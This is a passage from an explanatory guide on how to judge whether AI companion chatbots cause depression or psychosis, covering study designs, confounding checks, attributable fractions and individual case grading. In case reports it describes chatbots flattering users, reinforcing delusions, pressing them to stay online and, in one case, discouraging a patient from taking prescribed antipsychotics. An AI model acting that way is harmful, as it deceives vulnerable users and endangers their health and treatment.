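They then fit a simple model, called a marginal structural model, to the weighted group. For example, it might relate the risk of depression to the number of months of heavy use. The method comes from medicine, where doctors often choose a treatment based on symptoms that earlier treatment has changed.

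It depends on some demanding assumptions:

- At every step, the researchers have measured everything that influences both use and later harm. An unrecorded job loss that led to more chatting and more depression would bias the result.
- People with every kind of history have some chance of both heavy and light use. If all lonely people used the app heavily, there would be nobody to represent lonely light users.
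- "Heavy use" means much the same thing for everyone. It doesn't if the app pleads with some users and not others, or changes its model halfway through the study.
- The estimated chances are accurate. Small errors matter, because someone who makes a 25% choice three times in a row counts as 64 people.

Researchers often reduce the last problem with stabilised weights, which replace the 1 in the formula with the probability of the same choices given past use alone. They can also adjust for dropout by giving more weight to people who stayed when similar people tended to leave. Surveys like Folk and Dunn's provide the repeated measurements the method needs, but a four-month gap between surveys can hide the order of events. If someone became lonely in May and began chatting every night in June, the surveys might not show which came first.

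### Events that change use by accident

In a natural experiment, something outside the users' control changes their exposure. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences to compare the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group, as in the example of the shopper's spending.

Suppose one country requires a companion app to stop sending messages urging users to stay online. Users' average sleep there rises from 6.2 to 6.7 hours a night, while in a neighbouring country it rises from 6.3 to 6.5.

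effect = (6.7 − 6.2) − (6.5 − 6.3) = 0.3 hours

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that sleep would have changed by the same amount in both countries if the pleas had continued. Sleep levels in the two countries could differ at the start. Similar trends in earlier months make this assumption more believable but can't prove it, since a heatwave or an exam season might affect only one country that spring.

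Different events help answer different questions. An outage comes without warning, so it can show whether people sleep more on a night when the app is down, but it is too short to show much about the effects of months of use.

Age limits last longer. Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day, then ended their open-ended chats in late 2025. Researchers could compare users a few months short of 18 with users who had just turned 18, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Teenagers who lie about their age would blur the comparison, and some differences could come from leaving school, which many people do at about 18.

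A staggered launch gives some users a feature before others, but the standard analysis, difference-in-differences, can fail when the effect builds up. Suppose a feature adds one point to users' distress for every month they have it. One group gets it in January and another in July. From the end of June to the end of December, distress rises from 6 to 12 points in the first group and from 0 to 6 in the second. Both rise by 6, so comparing them gives an estimated effect of zero. Comparing each group only with people who do not yet have the feature avoids this error.

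A launch that reaches nearly everyone at once leaves no comparison group. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Reddit posts about emotional uses of ChatGPT, such as therapy and companionship, had appeared by March 2023 and increased dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The new model may have encouraged emotional use, but ChatGPT's growing popularity could also explain the increase, and posts about companionship do not measure harm.

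Researchers can also apply difference-in-differences to people who choose to start using an app, but this design is weaker because something must have led them to start. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched 1,984 Reddit users who wrote about their own Replika companion with thousands of people who posted about general chatbots, voice assistants or neither. They compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after the first post in a Replika forum.

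The share of posts with signs of loneliness rose by about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, and the share with signs of suicidal thinking rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points more. In the simpler matched comparison, suicidal language was 28% to 52% higher, depending on the comparison group. Results for anxiety were less consistent. Compared with people who posted about voice assistants, Replika users showed 20% less anxiety in the matched comparison but no significant difference in the difference-in-differences analysis.

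The researchers checked for parallel trends, but this can't rule out a shock that occurs just as someone starts using the app. Many of the 18 companion users they interviewed described starting while lonely, working remotely or short of other support. Someone who downloads Replika in the week after a bereavement may post about grief for a year regardless of the app's effect. The first forum post also marks when a person began discussing Replika on Reddit, which may be long after they began using it.

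Yuan and colleagues found their users through posts written from January 2023 onwards. In February 2023, Replika removed a feature that many users cared about deeply, so some of the distress in the "after" year may come from losing part of the app rather than from using it.

### What distress at withdrawal shows

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because children could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide, and companions that had flirted the day before began changing the subject. The removal is a good natural experiment because its timing didn't depend on how individual users were feeling.

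De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from 24 to 60. The update reached users everywhere, which left no unaffected group, so the researchers used the same weeks of 2022 for comparison. The share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022, a difference of 12 points. An ordinary update later in 2023 produced no such rise.

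That is strong evidence that the removal upset people on the forums. It is weaker evidence about the average user, because upset people have more reason to post and contented ones may have stayed away. The software also classified the emotion in each post, not the writer's mental health.

*Disrupted Companionship* looked for the same pattern in Reddit posts around 19 changes to AI companions. It used an interrupted time series, which tests for a sudden jump or a change of slope on the day of an event. Its wider list of 30 changes includes Character.AI's ban on minors and OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. On average, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thinking by 11.5%, though the 95% interval for suicidal thinking included a small fall. Stress then fell by about 0.4% a day.

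This result partly reflects how the researchers selected events. Unless a change cut off access to the companion entirely, they included it only if users had a documented negative reaction. The averages therefore do not describe a typical update.

An event may also have no single date, as with GPT-4o's withdrawal. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash, and then announced that access for software developers would end in February 2026. Users who protested under the hashtag #keep4o called the newer models "cold" and "robotic". By February, many of them had had months to prepare or move to another service, so comparing January with March would probably understate the reaction to a sudden loss.

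All this shows that people were attached to their companions. In a survey of 120 Replika users by De Freitas and colleagues, people expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app or car but less than a pet. This attachment does not show that using the companion harmed anyone, because people also grieve for things that were good for them. Someone may feel dreadful for weeks after their therapist moves abroad, even if the therapy helped. To find out whether using a companion is harmful, we would have to compare using it with never having started, whereas withdrawal only shows the effect of losing it rather than keeping it.

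*Disrupted Companionship* found that loneliness rose more after a company withdrew an AI companion if the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations. Investigators should therefore treat harm from a badly managed withdrawal and harm from earlier use as separate claims.

Later measurements are better evidence of how using a companion affected people. If users feel worse for three weeks after they stop, but a year later sleep more and see more friends than similar people who kept the companion, using it was probably harming them. If they are still worse off after a year, it may have been helping them, or they may have replaced it with something worse. Forum posts are poor evidence because people who recover tend to stop posting.

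In the abstention trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants gave up AI for two weeks. Of their written comments, 41.5% described better social interactions, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed ones. But these people had agreed to a paid break with a fixed end, and most used AI for practical tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how losing an AI companion overnight affects someone.

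### Delusions in health records

Doctors have also begun to search medical records for patients whose delusions seem linked to chatbots. A delusion is a false belief that a person firmly holds despite evidence against it. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the US. Lee (2026) gives the details in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*. The researchers searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms related to AI, then read the records of matching patients who had a diagnosis of psychosis. They judged that a chatbot had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total. The chatbot amplified existing distorted ideas in 18 of these patients. It seemed to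 set off symptoms in only three, who had none before.

Danish researchers searched for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to PsyPost. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. That is about 0.07% of the patients, five times the Vanderbilt figure, but the Danish figure covers more kinds of harm.

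Neither percentage measures the risk of using a chatbot, because the totals include patients who never used one and the notes may omit chatbot use that nobody asked about. Healthcare in Europe quotes Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, as calling the cases the tip of the iceberg. He may well be right, but clinicians could also have blamed chatbots for symptoms that would have worsened anyway. The researchers say their study does not document a direct causal relationship, and they also found patients whose chatbot use may have helped them.

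Case series like these have no comparison group, so they can't show whether delusions are more common among users than among similar non-users. Suppose psychosis begins in 25 of every 100,000 adults a year, and 10 million adults use chatbots heavily. About 2,500 of them would develop psychosis that year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of their delusions would probably involve the chatbot, because people incorporate things around them into their delusions.

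Comparisons within a case series can also mislead. According to Lee, 61% of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose symptoms had worsened were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of 17 patients who used chatbots in ordinary ways. Patients in a first episode may be more vulnerable, but clinicians also take a fuller history from someone they have never met, so they may be more likely to discover and record a chatbot's role.

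Single cases give more detail about the order of events. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student with no personal or family history of mental illness who used ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks. He came to believe he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently supported the idea. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

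This case is unusually strong because it involved no drugs, physical illness or earlier episodes. But mania often first appears in early adulthood and makes people sleep less, talk more and start ambitious projects, so some of the intense use could have been an early symptom.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes another case, in which a 19-year-old was already being treated for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with an AI chatbot. The chatbot could not have caused an illness he already had, though it might have made recovery harder.

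Case reports can reveal possible harms and suggest how they might happen. To find out whether chatbots raise the risk of psychosis, researchers could ask every patient with a first episode about their chatbot use in the year before symptoms began, and ask similar people without psychosis the same questions. Chat logs with timestamps would help, because patients and families may remember chatbot use better once they suspect it played a part. The researchers should also exclude use in the last few weeks before diagnosis, when the illness may already have been causing it.

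### Checking for hidden confounding

Researchers can test their adjustments by looking for an effect that cannot exist. For example, chatbot use this year can't have caused loneliness two years ago. Researchers can compare past loneliness in heavy and light users, making the same adjustments as in the main analysis except the one for earlier loneliness. If the heavy users were already lonelier, those adjustments have not made the groups comparable. The outcome used for this check must share hidden causes with the suspected harm, so appendicitis would be a poor choice in a study of loneliness. Researchers can also repeat the analysis as if an event had happened on another date, much as De Freitas and colleagues did with the same weeks of 2022. An apparent effect on the false date would suggest that something other than the event is producing the result.

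The E-value shows how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. For a relative risk (RR) above 1, the formula is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a relative risk of 1.5, this is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.4. A hidden factor linked equally strongly to use and harm could explain the whole association only if both relative risks were at least about 2.4, beyond what the researchers had already adjusted for. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

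Investigators should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If the interval runs from 1.1 to 2.0, the E-value for 1.1 is only about 1.4, so a much weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

The largest difference in suicidal language that Yuan and colleagues reported, 52%, corresponds very roughly to a relative risk of 1.5. An unmeasured factor could account for all of that difference if it were 2.4 times as common among people starting a companion app and made suicidal language 2.4 times as likely. A recent bereavement or breakup could plausibly be that much more common among them, and could easily have that large an effect. The matching used each person's earlier posts, so it would have missed a loss that came just before they started using the app.

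Several weaker confounders can also have the same combined effect as one strong confounder. The E-value covers only confounding, so a high value doesn't rule out reverse causation, a poor measure of loneliness, or bias from losing the worst-affected people from the study.

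## Attributing harm when several causes act together

A study that passes these checks supports a claim about general causation, meaning what happens across a group. An example is that heavy chatbot use can cause depression. A claim about specific causation would be that heavy use caused one particular person's depression. *Causation, Truth, and the Law* (2008) gives the example of John Smith, who has cancer after exposure to the chemical TCE. Even if TCE raises the rate of cancer in a population, whether it caused Smith's cancer depends on what would have happened to him without the exposure.

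An investigator needs evidence both that chatbots can cause depression and that a chatbot caused or helped cause this person's depression. If chatbots can't cause depression in anyone, they didn't cause it in this person. Even if they sometimes do, this person's depression could have come from the chatbot, a bereavement, or both.

Suppose researchers follow a large group of adults for a year and find these risks of a serious depressive episode. The figures are invented, and we assume that confounding and chance explain none of the differences.

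| | Not isolated | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Not a heavy chatbot user | 2% | 6% |
| Heavy chatbot user | 3% | 12% |

### Causes that work only in combination

Turning on a light takes a working bulb, sound wiring and a supply of power as well as the flip of a switch, though people naturally call the switch the cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use this example to introduce Rothman's model of causes. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the outcome. Each condition in the set is a component cause. Epidemiologists often draw the set as a pie, and the outcome occurs once every slice is in place.

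The component causes of a harm can occur years apart. Rothman and Greenland describe a head injury that damages someone's balance and, many years later, contributes to a fall on an icy path and a broken hip. Under Rothman's original 1976 definition, as quoted in *Educational note*, a cause can either initiate or permit the events that lead to an effect.

One set of causes that together produce depression might include nightly chatbot use, isolation, poor sleep and a family tendency to the illness. Another might include a divorce and a lost job, with no chatbot use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a similar mechanism for delusions, in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. They call the mechanism provisional.

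If causes work this way, the strength of a chatbot's effect depends on how common the other causes are among the people studied. In the example, heavy use multiplies the risk by 1.5 for people who are not isolated and by 2 for people who are. If 10% of heavy users and 10% of other people are isolated, the overall relative risk is about 1.6. If half of each group is isolated, it is about 1.9. A study of students in shared housing could therefore find a weaker effect than a study of people who live alone, even if everyone used the same app. Before using a relative risk from a study, an investigator should check that its participants had similar lives to the people in the investigation.

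### Judging whether chatbots can cause the harm

To decide whether an association is causal, epidemiologists often start with nine considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which works with the World Health Organization on drug safety, applies them to groups of reports about a side effect and uses a separate system for single cases, according to its *Clinical assessment*.

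| Consideration | Supporting evidence for chatbots would be | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Heavy users have several times the risk of other people | Strong confounding also produces large ratios, and a real cause can have a small one |
| Consistency | Trials, surveys and health records agree | A real effect may appear only where the other components are present |
| Specificity | Pleas to stay online delay bedtime but do not make people wake in the night | Most causes have several effects |
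| Temporality | Heavy use came before the depression | Many things come before a depression |
| Gradient | Harm rises with hours of use | Some effects have thresholds or peaks, and a confounder can rise with use too |
| Plausibility | There is a believable mechanism | Believability depends on what people already think |
| Coherence | The claim fits what doctors know about depression | That knowledge may be wrong |
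| Experiment | Harm falls after a company removes the pleas | Something else may have changed too |
| Analogy | Gambling machines cause similar harm | An imaginative person can find an analogy for almost anything |

Hill did not intend these as a checklist. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes him as saying they were not "hard and fast rules of evidence", and *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* quotes his warning that none is indisputable or indispensable. Rothman and Greenland find exceptions to, or practical problems with, all of them except temporality, since a cause has to come before its effect. Even temporality is easy to misuse. If a person was depressed before downloading an app, the app did not start that depression, but it could still start depression in someone else.

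Hill's argument from strength was that any other explanation for the huge excess of lung cancer among smokers would have to involve something so closely tied to smoking that researchers would easily detect it. Researchers have reported much smaller associations for chatbots, so the argument gives little support for treating them as causal. On consistency, Hill gave most weight to similar results from quite different methods. Investigators often misjudge consistency by counting statistically significant results, because two studies can find exactly the same effect and only the larger one may reach significance.

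The result of an experiment can also have more than one explanation. Rothman and Greenland imagine someone who believes that swamp gas causes malaria and tests the idea by draining swamps. Malaria falls, as predicted, but because there are fewer mosquitoes. Similarly, people who give up AI for two weeks may feel less lonely because they spend less time looking at a screen, whatever was on it.

An investigator should not dismiss a proposed harm from chatbots merely because it sounds implausible. In 1861 a writer ridiculed the idea that travellers caught typhus from vermin, but body lice turned out to spread it.

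Randomised trials have found that a chatbot's style can affect how attached people become and whom they want to confide in, so the evidence for both effects is fairly good. The evidence that heavy use can cause a depressive episode is much weaker and comes mainly from surveys, forum posts and case reports.

### Why the shares add up to 125%

Of 100 people in the example who are isolated and use the chatbot heavily, 12 have a serious depressive episode over the year. Without the chatbot their risk would be 6%, so removing it would prevent 6 of the 12 cases, or 50%. If they kept the chatbot but were no longer isolated, their risk would be 3%, so ending the isolation would prevent 9 of the 12, or 75%. Each percentage is an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure, and the two add up to 125%.

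The total exceeds 100% because some cases need both causes, and removing either one prevents them.

| Type of case | Number | Prevented by removing the chatbot | Prevented by ending isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would occur anyway | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs heavy use but not isolation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs isolation but not heavy use | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Needs both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 9 |

Removing both causes would prevent 10 cases. The two columns add up to 15 because both include the same five people. This breakdown assumes that neither cause protects anyone from depression, and that nobody has a depression that each cause could have produced on its own.

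The total share of an effect attributed to its causes has no upper limit. *The causal pie model* gives the example of the lights in a house, which need bulbs, wires, switches, a grid and a power source. If any one of these is missing, there is no light, so each accounts for 100% of the light and the total is 500%.

The belief that shares must add up to 100% has caused errors in past disputes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this fallacious, because smoking and a workplace chemical can both contribute to the same cancer. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it argued that because isolation explains 75% of the depression,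 the chatbot can explain at most 25%.

The 50% figure also assumes that the chatbot did not help to isolate anyone. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) points out that removing one risk factor can change another, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. Suppose 40 of the 100 people became isolated because of the chatbot. Without it, their risk would have been 2%, not 6%. The expected number of cases without the chatbot would then be 4.4, so the chatbot's attributable fraction would be 63%.

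### Dividing the risk into shares

Sometimes an investigator needs shares that add up to the whole, for example to rank the causes. Shapley values provide them. The method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each cause the average amount by which it raised the risk.

| Order | Points added by the chatbot | Points added by isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot first | 1 (from 2% to 3%) | 9 (from 3% to 12%) |
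| Isolation first | 6 (from 6% to 12%) | 4 (from 2% to 6%) |
| Average | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The shares and the 2 points of baseline risk add up to 12. In effect, the method assigns each cause the cases that need only that cause, plus half of the five that need both.

Ferguson and colleagues use the same kind of averaging to divide the burden of stroke among ten risk factors, in data from 32 countries. Ten factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so the researchers average over a random sample of those orders.

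Removing the chatbot would prevent six of the 12 cases, so its 3.5 points are not a count of the cases it caused. Splitting the joint cases equally is a convention about fairness, and no fact about depression makes it correct. Rothman and Greenland make a similar point about a strain of chicken that develops yellow legs only if it eats yellow corn. The genes and the corn are both necessary, and there is no reasonable way to allocate part of the colour to each. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, note that how two responsible parties should share the cost of a joint case is a legal question, not a scientific one.

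The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose every isolated person both lives alone and has no close friends, and neither condition adds any risk without the other. If the analyst lists these as two causes, the method splits the five joint cases three ways, and the chatbot's share falls from 3.5 points to about 2.7, even though nothing about the chatbot or its users has changed. An investigator should fix the list of causes before seeing the results, and report both the Shapley values and how many cases removing each cause would prevent.

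### From the group to one person

Tom, an invented user, is one of the 12. He is 41 and isolated, and he had used a companion app heavily for five months when he became seriously depressed. An investigator who knows nothing else about him can use the group's figures to make a starting estimate of the probability of causation, the chance that he would have avoided the depression without the app.

Let R₁ be the risk with the exposure and R₀ the risk without it. If R₀ of the risk would have been there anyway, the exposure accounts for the rest:

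probability of causation = (R₁ − R₀) / R₁

Dividing the top and bottom by R₀ gives the usual form, where RR is the relative risk:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

For a heavy user who is not isolated, the relative risk is 3/2, or 1.5, and the probability is 33%. For Tom, the relative risk is 12/6, or 2, and the probability is exactly 50%, just short of the "more likely than not" standard that many courts use. These probabilities are only as precise as the study behind them. If the 95% interval for a relative risk of 2 ran from 1.4 to 2.9, the probability would range from 29% to 66%.

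In this example, isolation makes the chatbot a more likely cause of Tom's depression because it also makes people more sensitive to heavy use, though a company might well present isolation as the real explanation. If the two risks added up instead, isolated heavy users would have a risk of 7% rather than 12%, and the probability that the chatbot caused Tom's depression would be only 14%. Whether a rival cause weakens the case against the chatbot therefore depends on how the two causes combine. An investigator can learn this only from a study that includes people with each cause alone.

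### Why the formula can understate the chatbot's role

Greenland and Robins object that the formula counts only people who would have escaped the harm within the study period. It leaves out people who would have become ill anyway, but later. The exposure contributed to their illness too, because without it they would have stayed healthy longer.

Suppose heavy use halves the time before each person becomes depressed. Someone who would have become ill in month 20 becomes ill in month 10, and someone who would have become ill in month 8 does so in month 4. If the risk is steady over time, then without the chatbot about 6 of the 12 people would have stayed well until the following year, and the other 6 would have become ill later in the same year. The formula gives 50%, although the chatbot brought forward all 12 episodes.

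The chatbot might instead have caused six of the episodes and had nothing to do with the other six. The yearly risks would be the same in both cases, so a larger study of the same kind couldn't show which was true. Greenland and Robins illustrate the problem with 24 cases of leukaemia among people exposed to radiation, where 18 would be expected without it. The formula gives 25%, but the radiation might have contributed to every case.

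The formula also leaves out severity. A chatbot could make an episode longer or worse without affecting whether it happens. This may have happened to Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's patient, who already had psychosis when he began using a chatbot heavily.

This objection shows only that the chatbot may have contributed more often than the formula suggests. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, replies to objections by Greenland that they may be true, but the party making the claim must prove them. That seems reasonable, but figures on yearly risk can't provide the proof. It would have to come from knowledge of how the harm develops or from the person's own history.

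Even a proven contribution to harm may be small. Bringing a depression forward by a week does much less damage than bringing it forward by ten years. Greenland and Robins compare two genetic diseases that lead to early death. Tay-Sachs disease kills in early childhood, while people with Huntington's disease usually live well into adulthood, yet the share of early deaths to which the genes contribute is close to 100% in both groups. Greenland and Robins suggest also estimating the healthy time lost. Researchers can estimate the average loss by comparing exposed and unexposed groups.

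### How much the data can narrow the answer

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, keep to the narrower question of whether the person would have escaped the harm. They show that group data usually give only a range for the answer, even without confounding. When the exposure raises the average risk, the range is

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(R₁, 1 − R₀) / R₁

where "min" means the smaller of the two values. For Tom, the range is 50% to 100%. For a heavy user who is not isolated, it is 33% to 100%. The usual formula gives the lower end, and it is exact only if the exposure never prevents the harm.

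That assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because some people may benefit from using them. Of the 100 isolated users, 12 became depressed with the chatbot and 6 would have become depressed without it. If the chatbot protected two of those six, only four of the 12 would have become depressed anyway, and the chatbot caused the other eight cases. The probability of causation rises from 50% to 67%. If the average risks stay the same, evidence that a chatbot protects some users therefore makes it more likely that it harmed those who became depressed.

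Confounding can make the estimate too high or too low. In an invented lawsuit that Tian and Pearl describe, a drug company cites a trial in which 16 of 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who did not get it. From these figures, the formula gives a 12.5% probability that the drug caused a user's death. But among people who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The two groups are the same size, so deaths among non-users alone come to 14 per 1,000 of the whole population, which equals the trial's estimate of the death rate if nobody took the drug. So no user would have died without the drug, and the true probability is 100%.

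Tian and Pearl made up these numbers to illustrate the point. With chatbots, the correction would probably lower the probability instead of raising it. If people who choose heavy use were already more vulnerable and would have had a risk of 8% without it, the probability for Tom would start at 33% instead of 50%.

More detail about the people in a study can narrow the bounds on the probability of causation. *Stratified Analysis of `Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) calculates the bounds separately for people with different characteristics and then combines them. Real exposures also have more than two levels, such as light, moderate and heavy use. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that a single formula, using data from both experiments and everyday life, gives the narrowest possible bounds for any number of levels of exposure and outcome.

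### Evidence about the person

A formula for a group cannot use what an investigator learns about Tom himself. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean court case about smoking, argues that the statistical estimate should be weighed with all the other evidence, and that a relative risk below 2 does not rule out causation.

In principle, evidence about an individual changes the odds. The probability that a chatbot caused Tom's depression starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If his records contain something that is twice as common when a chatbot caused the depression as when it did not, the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability 67%. Researchers have not established such ratios for chatbots, so the exact figure would be a guess. The reasoning is still useful because the investigator has to consider how often the same evidence would appear if the chatbot had not caused the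 depression. Late-night messages, for example, are weak evidence, since depressed people often sleep badly whether or not they use a chatbot.

It makes sense to start with timing. Tom's log should show when his use became heavy, and other records should show when he first slept badly or stopped seeing people. Morrin et al. (2026) note in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may precede a more serious crisis. If these signs appeared before Tom began using the chatbot heavily, his illness may have led to the heavy use.

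Published cases often lack the necessary detail. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a collection of cases and commentary, notes that one of its sources did not systematically measure intensity of use. An investigator with Tom's log can do better by comparing Tom's weekly hours of use with his mood in the following weeks.

A person's psychiatric history can count for or against the chatbot as a cause. If Tom had been depressed every winter for six years, another winter episode could be explained without the chatbot. A first episode at 41, in June, is more suggestive of the chatbot's influence. But a history of illness does not rule out the chatbot, because the illness may have contributed by making the person sensitive to it. History also may not distinguish harmed users from others. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*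 (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen had previously taken psychiatric medication, as had 16 of the 17 who used AI in ordinary ways.

Transcripts show what the chatbot wrote and whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, but not what the user felt. Morrin et al. argue that similar words can reflect very different states of mind, so researchers should link transcripts to data on sleep, behaviour and health. If the app wrote that Tom's friends had abandoned him, the investigator should check what he did next, such as whether he cancelled a visit the following day.

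Other possible causes need the same scrutiny as the chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions whose chat log began three months before she reached hospital. The chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, a fast heartbeat and fluctuating confusion, so doctors investigated whether a physical illness was responsible.

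When the risk from each possible cause is known, an investigator can compare the risks directly. *Medicolegal Causation Investigation of Bacterial Endocarditis Associated with an Oral Surgery Practice* does this for a woman with a heart infection. It divides the risk among patients at her dental surgery, where 14 of 3,756 became infected (0.37%), by her risk from other causes, such as age and valve disease. For Tom, the comparison might be with the risk of depression in the months after losing a job. This method treats the causes as alternatives, so it can mislead when they work together.

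### A case with too many explanations

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) gives an unusually detailed example. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took a large dose of psychedelic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next week he slept about five hours in total and talked at length with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected. The transcript shows the chatbot affirming this belief, playing down the possibility of mania and discouraging him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed.

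The doctors concluded that the drugs were the more likely cause of the illness and that any contribution from the chatbot was speculative. That seems right for the onset. There is better evidence that the chatbot contributed to a narrower harm, the delay in treatment. Its advice matched what the man did, and when he refused the olanzapine he said that advice from a chatbot had influenced him. But people in a manic state often refuse medication without such advice. An investigator should assess each harm separately, because a chatbot may have done much to prolong an illness that it played no part in starting.

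The man also did not ask for flattery in the chat transcript that Shah and Morrin saw, but they could not rule out that he had done so in another chat. He later gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional. This hints at what might have happened with a more cautious chatbot, but one reply to one prompt is weak evidence about a long conversation.

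### Stopping and restarting

In drug safety, dechallenge means stopping a suspected drug to see whether the symptoms ease. In Shah and Morrin's case, staff banned ChatGPT as part of the man's care plan, and he improved over two weeks. But he had also stopped taking illegal drugs, started olanzapine and received help with sleep. When he later entered another hospital, he was still mildly manic, although restricting chatbots had remained part of his plan. The ban therefore provides little evidence about the chatbot's role.

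Dechallenge is also harder to interpret for chatbots than for most drugs. A drug leaves the body in days or weeks, but Tom's lost friendships won't come back when he deletes the app. He may feel worse at first because he misses it. *Adverse drug reactions* (2000) lists delayed reactions and withdrawal reactions among the harms drugs can cause, and chatbots might cause similar ones. The app may therefore have harmed Tom even if he doesn't improve after deleting it, and any improvement might have happened anyway, since most depressive episodes eventually lift.

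The evidence is stronger if he stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a broken phone, and began no new treatment. Several depression scores from before and after he stopped would also make noise a less likely explanation for the change.

Rechallenge means giving the drug again to see whether the symptoms return. Nobody should deliberately do this with a chatbot suspected of causing serious depression or delusions. The harm could include suicide, and the person gains nothing from the test that could justify the risk. The result would also be unreliable, because Tom now expects the app to harm him, and the company may have replaced the model. If he returns to the app by his own choice, the investigator can still use the dates of his return and of any relapse.

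### Grading the case

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed the WHO-UMC system, which sorts individual drug cases into six categories. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* describes the system, and *The West Africa Lassa fever Consortium pre-positioned protocol* lists the criteria for use in a drug trial. The right-hand column adapts these criteria to Tom's case.

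| Category | Main criteria for a drug | Equivalent for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing and response to stopping, no other explanation, a recognised and specific effect, and rechallenge if necessary | Out of reach, because depression has no feature specific to chatbots |
| Probable | Reasonable timing and response to stopping, with other causes unlikely; rechallenge not required | Heavy use came first, nothing else had gone wrong, and he recovered after stopping without treatment |
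| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain it | Heavy use came first, but he had also lost his job |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and other causes are plausible | He became depressed the day after he downloaded the app, a week after his mother died |
| Conditional | More data needed or under examination | The company has not yet handed over his log |
| Unassessable | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | The log no longer exists and he cannot remember the dates |

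Researchers have adapted these categories to treatments other than drugs. In *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, reviewers counted a general reaction as related in time only if it occurred during the procedure or immediately afterwards. That rule would exclude almost all cumulative harm, so investigators studying chatbots need to set a longer period in advance and justify it.

The system has a more serious weakness when causes interact, because it counts every other explanation as a reason to doubt the suspected one. Tom's isolation would probably keep his case at "possible", even though in this example it makes the chatbot a more likely cause. An investigator should therefore record whether each of the other possible causes might have acted instead of the chatbot or together with it.

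Two people should grade each case independently, as with labels on transcripts. Bergson and colleagues' raters agreed on 83% of judgements about how a chatbot had interacted with a patient's psychosis, and a third person settled disagreements.

### Several AI products at once

Tom may also have asked a general assistant about his relationships and spent his evenings watching recommended videos. When several AI products are involved, the shares of harm attributed to each can add up to far less than the total.

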